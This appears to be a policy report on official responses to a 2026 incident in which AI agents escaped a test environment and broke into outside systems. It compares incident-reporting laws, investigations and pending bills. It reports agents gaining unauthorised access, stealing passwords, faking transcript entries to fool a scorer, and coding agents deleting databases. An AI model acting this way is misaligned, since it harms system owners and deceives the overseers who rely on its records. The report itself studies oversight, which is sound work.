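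- Also in August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its advice on agents, and the White House outlined to a few technology companies a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before wide release. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that more than two dozen advocates asked the White House to publish it.
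- The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in the same month. By 21 September the European Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.
- In early September California's attorney general opened an investigation of the breach. A subpoena on 30 September extended to other incidents involving OpenAI's models.
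- On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside checks of AI.
- On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions on behalf of a Senate subcommittee, to be answered by 1 October.
- On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then made the June intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal public, as Ortutay recounts.
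- On 4 October President Donald Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, as the Washington Examiner (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
- In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, dates the start of its inquiry to the summer.
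- On 19 October the British government tabled its amendment on AI-related security incidents. The country's four digital regulators published their common position on personal agents the same month, and the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance followed in November.
- On 19 November members of the US House of Representatives formed a group on AI safety. Seven of its 26 founders were Republicans, and they named the breach as a reason for it, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.
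- In the week to 4 December the Super Intelligence Force gave the leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, report Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Most of this fits the expected order. Inquiries came within a month, and guidance followed soon after. The companies' pledges came slightly early, with an initiative in late July that preceded the first official letter, but this is a minor exception because companies can act faster than prosecutors.

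No authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to suspend anything, and the company itself chose to make the pauses that did occur. According to Ortutay, OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models on 26 September, and two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. An airline regulator could have grounded the fleet in July. The AI Office has had comparable powers since August, but the lawyers Soares consulted disagree about whether those powers cover a model that is still in testing.

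California's two statutes came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, far sooner than the expected order would suggest. Kingdon's idea of a ready-made proposal explains the speed, because legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, 17 months before the breach. One provides for independent organisations to assess the most capable models, and the other for a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are not until January 2028 and January 2029. Neither bill includes a kill switch, which LaCasse notes was part of an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed two years before.

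Several of the other reactions also had origins before July. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported on 13 June that a coalition of states was already asking the company for documents. The AI Office gained its powers in August because the AI Act had fixed the date two years earlier. The British government attached its amendment to a cybersecurity bill that had been before Parliament since November 2025. The breach added to this activity by giving officials with existing powers something specific to ask about and legislators with existing bills a reason to hurry.

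People close to the most serious negotiations in the Senate attributed them largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, rather than to the breach, LaCasse reports. Coxon had warned that the race to build AI that improves itself could end in human extinction. A resignation on principle is closer to Kingdon's powerful symbol than to Birkland's sudden accident, so the broader definition fits this case better. But senators may have been more receptive to the warning because they had spent the summer reading about escaped agents, and the effects of the resignation and the breach can't be separated.

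### Where the bills stand

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Congress had enacted none of the safety bills below by early December.

At least one of the proposals predates the breach. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, more than two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two other House members had released their own discussion draft on 4 June. Moran later became a co-chair of the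 House group on AI safety.

The three most detailed proposals are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Trading firms fought hardest against giving a regulator access to their code, and AI companies may well resist resident evaluators in the same way.

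| Measure | Sponsors | First public step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | Introduced 25 June 2026 | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte co-led the original version | Earlier version, since revised | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Announced about 1 December 2026 | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Published about 1 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
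| Hawley–Blumenthal AI bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Before mid-September 2026 | Not enacted |
| Senate compromise bill | Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune | Talks reported 10 September 2026 | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Introduced September 2026 | Not enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State legislators | Introduced February 2025 | Signed 9 September 2026 |

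The Senate came closest in September. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. OpenAI was also lobbying for a national safety law. The problem and the proposals that Kingdon describes were therefore both in place, and an industry that might have resisted was at least partly in favour.

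In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections in early November. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and that it was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bill before the elections.

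Public attention had not faded by the election. More than half of voters considered AI a major issue, according to polling that the House group cited, and 43% trusted neither party to handle it. But the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse then, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, but the president will still be able to veto what it passes.

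## Which failures must be reported

A reportable incident is one serious enough that the law requires a company to notify an authority within a set time. In the autumn of 2026, while Congress debated its bills, no federal law clearly required American developers to report an agent that had broken out of a test. The existing duties came from the EU and California, and New York and Illinois will add their own on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach met the EU's threshold.

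### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
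- serious harm to property or the environment

An intrusion that does none of these things is not a serious incident, however alarming it is.

Two other articles impose duties based on this definition. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but within 10 days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has failed. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply. Reports normally go to the member state where the incident happened. But under amendments to the Act that took effect in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose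 model and receives incident reports about them.

Article 55 matters more to the large developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. Other serious harms have a limit of 15 days. The five-day category is odd because Article 3 doesn't include cybersecurity breaches in its list of harms.

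### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of event. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

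Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The last item shows that the law covers models a company has never released.

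Members of the public can also file reports through the state's portal, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes all submissions as confidential. The legislature will get its first annual report on these incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and outsiders have no official count until then.

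Fischer and Presta note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours for reporting. The shorter deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

### Older thresholds in aviation, road transport and finance

Annex 13 to the international treaty on civil aviation distinguishes accidents from serious incidents. An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft. A serious incident is one in which the circumstances indicate that an accident was highly likely. According to the annex, the two differ only in their result. In February 2023, a cargo plane landing at Austin, Texas, came within about 50 metres of an airliner taking off from the same runway. No one was hurt and neither aircraft was damaged, but American investigators examined the incident as thoroughly as they do many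 crashes.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. It requires reports of crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that assists a human driver, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A car that runs a red light and hits nothing does not have to be reported, but a crash can be reportable even if it injures no one.

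Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014 after a run of failures at stock exchanges, has the lowest threshold. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues. An "SCI event" is a disruption of their important systems, a breach of the rules by those systems, or any unauthorised entry into them. They must report an intrusion even if the intruder does nothing.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
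|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The Act's four harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same four harms, from a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Member state's authority, or AI Office | Mostly set by member states |
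| California SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | In New York, $1 million for a first violation |
| Annex 13 | Accident, or high probability of one | Without delay | Investigators where it happened, who notify the other countries involved | Set by national law |
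| Standing General Order, as amended in 2025 | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployed or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles | NHTSA | About $28,000 per violation per day, up to a cap |
| Regulation SCI | Disruption, rule breach or intrusion | At once, in writing within 24 hours; quarterly for minor disruptions and intrusions | SEC | Set case by case |

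### Four incidents against the definitions

At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's clause on deception could apply. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

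The agents had also faked entries in their own transcripts, but this evidence became public only after the state had given its answer. Wijk and colleagues reported it on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing. A prosecutor could argue that the faking was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. That argument would probably fail, because the faked entries were small trials meant to fool a scorer and hardly show a higher risk of catastrophe.

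The breach fits the EU's definition only a little better. The agents stole passwords and altered one private code repository, and it is debatable whether that counts as serious harm to property. The breach does fit the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. Of the four incidents, it is the only one known to have been reported to a regulator under an AI law.

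The entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal met none of the definitions, because the agent reached no personal information and disrupted nothing. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the entry to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Under a rule like the one in Article 73, which accepts an incomplete first report, an unfinished investigation would not justify such a delay. But none of the AI laws would have directed the report to the Australian government, since each names its own authorities as recipients. Annex 13 handles this better because the country where an accident happens notifies the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, so affected governments don't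 have to rely on the manufacturer to inform them.

The attack on RubyGems in May is harder to classify. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article treats a report as compulsory but says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained the power to fine companies for ignoring it. In California, the attack fell outside SB 53 for the same reasons as the Hugging Face breach.

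The database deletions at Replit and PocketOS did more obvious damage to a customer than the Medicare intrusion, but they probably fall outside every AI law in the table. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and a lost database falls far below California's threshold. A deletion would be reportable under Article 55 only if it counted as serious harm to property, and European law does not clearly treat data as property. The developer of the underlying model might also never learn of the deletion. An older law could apply instead if the database held personal data about people in the EU. Its loss may then be a personal data breach, which the company must report to the data protection regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put those people at risk.

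Fischer and Presta note that Google took nearly two months to disclose Gemini's intrusions. Even a timely report would not have informed the public, because California's law would have let Google keep it confidential and the EU requires reporting to the authorities rather than the public.

### Whether the EU's duty covered the Hugging Face breach

Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may not have been a serious incident at all, because it caused none of the harms in Article 3. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models support the wider reading, because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the guidelines are not binding, and neither they nor a voluntary code can add a fifth harm to the four in Article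 3. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers Article 73 but not the duty in Article 55.

The larger disagreement is about whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because the research model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Article 3 supports this reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, its developer has no Article 55 duties for it.

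The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A duty to assess development risks would mean little if it began only after development ended. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the Commission has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

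The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a closed test into real systems. Hugging Face's servers were real, but Article 3 defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend such a trial, so the exception is a poor fit for an escape.

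A simpler argument for a duty to report relies on the roughly 5% of agents in the attack that did not run on the research model. The other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so the exemption cannot cover it, because it applies only to what happens before a model's release. On this view, OpenAI had to report the breach if it was serious enough, whatever the status of the research model. The argument would not apply if every agent ran on an unreleased model.

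No court has ruled on any of this, and OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office made a ruling less urgent. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. A company could contest the Act's reach by refusing such a request. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle the matter earlier, through the Code or new guidance, and points out that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

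California's law clearly covers models still inside the laboratory, but it requires almost no reporting of incidents short of injury or catastrophe. The EU's threshold is lower, but the duty to report may not begin until a model leaves the laboratory, and most of the known intrusions happened during tests.

### The case for counting near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends a legal duty to report near misses, as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. The reasoning, as in aviation, is that luck often determines whether a failure does harm, near misses are more common than disasters, and a regulator that waits for a disaster learns the same lesson after more harm has been done.

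OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which led staff to the agents' misuse of the software store, is a good test of this reasoning. Under a near-miss rule with a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With California's 15-day deadline instead, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. But a deadline helps only if someone recognises that the event must be reported. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so they might well have concluded that there was nothing to report.

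Opponents of a low threshold reply that regulators would get more reports than they could handle. In aviation, NASA's voluntary, confidential scheme for American pilots, controllers and others receives around 100,000 reports a year. It can handle them because it has specialist analysts and nearly fifty years of practice. California's emergency office has neither for AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will determine how well SB 53 works, but also urges the state to make sure that companies report enough.

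The vehicle order produced far fewer reports. From July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 130 crashes of self-driving vehicles and 392 of cars with driver assistance, or about 50 a month in all, few enough for a national regulator to read. No injury was reported in 108 of the 130 self-driving crashes. The figures were hard to compare, which was a more serious weakness than the number of reports. Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically while many other makers depend on complaints from owners. Even with so few reports, NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025. It allowed five days instead of one for the most urgent reports, and no longer required reports of self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no other serious consequence, or of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because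 a vehicle needed towing.

AI agents could generate many more reports than cars, and it is less obvious what to count. A crash is one event, but the Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each participating agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that round of tests alone, and many probed the systems around them. Requiring a report for every such attempt would produce mostly uninformative reports, so a workable rule would probably need a clearer trigger, such as an agent gaining access that nobody had given it.

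Part of the problem is sorting incidents, which a common format would make easier. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* urges the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to adopt standard categories for incidents and near misses, including the cause, the harm avoided and the control that prevented it. AIUC insures AI agents and would benefit from such data, but the suggestion is still sensible. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining compulsory and voluntary reports, which would let a legislature keep the compulsory category small.

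Regulation SCI offers a compromise that could suit agents. Exchanges report significant events immediately and list minor disruptions and intrusions in a quarterly summary, so the SEC learns of small failures without having to respond to each. The weakness is that the company decides which events are minor. In April 2021 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, learned of a possible intrusion into its network and took four days to conclude that the effect was negligible. The rule required the company's exchanges to tell the SEC immediately, without waiting to finish their assessment, and in 2024 the company paid $10 million to settle the case.

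## Who investigates, and what must be handed over

After an incident is reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. Some investigators look for causes, to prevent a repeat, while others try to establish who broke a duty and what the penalty should be. The official inquiries into the July 2026 breach have nearly all been about fault. OpenAI invited the main outside study of causes and agreed to its terms.

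### Why aviation separates causes from fault

Annex 13 makes prevention the only aim of an air accident investigation, with the words "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." This is because a mechanic who fears prosecution may keep quiet about a skipped check, and other crews will go on flying with the same fault. Annex 13 therefore keeps safety investigations separate from court cases. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm it may do to future investigations.

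In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, because the FAA's own decisions can contribute to a crash. The NTSB can take custody of wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes the probable cause and its recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days but may reject.

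The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise through its party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturers, the pilots' union and others involved in the accident to lend engineers, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. These parties help collect facts and may submit their own conclusions, while the NTSB does the analysis and controls what becomes public. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released its own account. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, after Boeing gave reporters unpublished details. The system is still vulnerable because, as a RAND study pointed out in 2000, a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer the inquiry it is helping.

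American law bars any part of an NTSB report from being used as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Lawyers can still use the facts NTSB investigators collected, so victims can sue, but they need their own experts to establish fault. The bar does not apply to criminal cases.

NASA's confidential reporting scheme protects individuals. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA crew descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, and United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally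 avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

In California in 2023, the same officials who asked for the facts of a self-driving car crash could also take away the company's permits. Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, is the best-documented test of how candid a company is under those conditions.

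On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the taxi drove on for about six metres with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

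Cruise staff learned of the dragging from the car's video within hours. The next day they met officials of the city, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's driverless permits. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging that followed. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video at the first meeting. It also showed reporters footage that stopped before the dragging.

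Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm concluded in January 2024 that staff had relied on the full video to inform officials of the dragging, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. But a bad connection can't explain why Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Cruise's chosen firm was more lenient than the prosecutors, which is a reason for caution about any inquiry whose investigator the company picks.

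| Consequence for Cruise | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspended its driverless permits | 24 October 2023 | Both: unsafe vehicles, and misrepresentation of safety information |
| Recall of software in 950 cars | November 2023 | The crash |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8–12 million | 2024 | The crash |
| California Public Utilities Commission fine, $112,500 | June 2024 | The reporting |
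| NHTSA consent order, $1.5 million and two years of closer supervision | September 2024 | The reporting |
| Deferred prosecution agreement, $500,000 | November 2024 | The reporting |

The three fines, all for Cruise's reporting, came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

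The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, so it is unclear how much the concealment contributed to the suspension. But the DMV learned of the dragging only because another agency happened to mention it. A duty to report is weak unless the authority can also get the raw records and compare them with the company's account.

### OpenAI's invited investigators

METR and Redwood Research came closest to an investigation of causes. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions about the models, their instructions and the agents' behaviour. OpenAI requested one of them, which asked whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training,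 whether it fitted a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers therefore had no mandate to examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, although that date was within the agreed period.

The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could request data and question staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. On their first two visits, they received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided almost 1,200 transcripts. They then revised their report substantially.

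OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contradicts OpenAI on the agents' motive and describes at length how the agents faked their records. A commenter on the LessWrong copy therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The concern about future access has some merit, though. Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need an airline's goodwill to get into the next crash site, Wijk and colleagues worried about discouraging other developers from inviting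 outsiders, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting.

OpenAI also hired advisers, among them the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### Preservation letters and subpoenas

In a letter of 3 August, Iowa's attorney general and 14 others listed eleven categories of material for OpenAI to keep, including records of the unreleased model, earlier intrusions and staff concerns about testing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a letter is a standard first step before a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI did not have to hand anything over, but a court could penalise it for destroying the material if litigation follows. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to halt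 its tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office went further on 20 August, issuing a subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, covering the breach, the test behind it and every other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. OpenAI had to itemise whatever it withheld as legally privileged, account for missing documents and supply a sworn statement. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the deadline is 14 September and that the subpoena specifies no penalty. OpenAI would have grounds to contest the subpoena's scope because none of the requests mentions harm to people in Alabama.

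One request was for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had ever raised a concern about the safety of any model test. Such a list could lead investigators to the people who saw the warnings. It could also make employees afraid to raise concerns, because doing so would put their names in a prosecutor's file. NASA's scheme removes names to avoid that fear.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The announcement describes the subject as "incidents", in the plural (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).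 Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has been transparent (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

If the two figures count the same kind of event, they are the best evidence so far of how much more a company discloses when compelled. OpenAI's case differs from Cruise's because Cruise gave a regulator a false report, while OpenAI, by California's own account, gave investigators the larger number. The dispute is about what OpenAI told the public, and it had no general duty to publish every incident.

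The US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made demands too. Senator Hawley's 16 questions had no legal force on their own, although a Senate subcommittee can issue subpoenas. Reports that the FTC was likely to widen its inquiry appeared the day before California announced its subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The FTC's subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce such demands, but it usually keeps the answers confidential unless it brings a case.

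### Requests from Brussels and London

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. By most accounts, the requests about the summer's intrusions came in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and model monitoring, according to a statement by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

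The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them, so the EU can already choose an investigator that OpenAI would not have invited. There is no sign that it has used this power on the July breach. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

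Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced on 8 October that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. It found no one in breach but conceded that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO's remit is personal data, which was a small part of what went wrong in July.

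| Investigator | Who chose it | What it can compel | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, for comparison | Congress, by statute | Records, testimony and wreckage | Full reports, with most of the evidence |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Nothing | A 91-page report that OpenAI could redact |
| Fifteen attorneys general | Their own offices | Nothing by letter | The letter |
| Alabama | Its attorney general | Documents and written answers | The subpoena |
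| California | Its attorney general | Documents and answers | A summary of the subpoena, then the complaint |
| FTC | The agency itself | Documents and testimony | Confirmation of the inquiry |
| EU AI Office | The Commission, under the AI Act | Documents, information and access to models | Brief public statements |
| ICO | The regulator itself | Nothing by informal enquiry; information by formal notice | A statement of its enquiries |

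### The case for an investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national safety board for algorithms in 2016. The Decoder reported that after the July breach, METR called for developers to log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper outside investigation. A standing board would make such investigations compulsory and let someone other than the developer set their scope.

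The best argument for a board is the scope of what it could investigate. The investigators with technical skill could look only at what OpenAI had agreed to, and those with legal powers were looking for breaches of consumer or product law. No outside body has published an account of why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. A board could also compare companies and check, for example, whether the intrusions during Irregular's tests for three developers had a common cause, which an investigator admitted by only one of them can't do.

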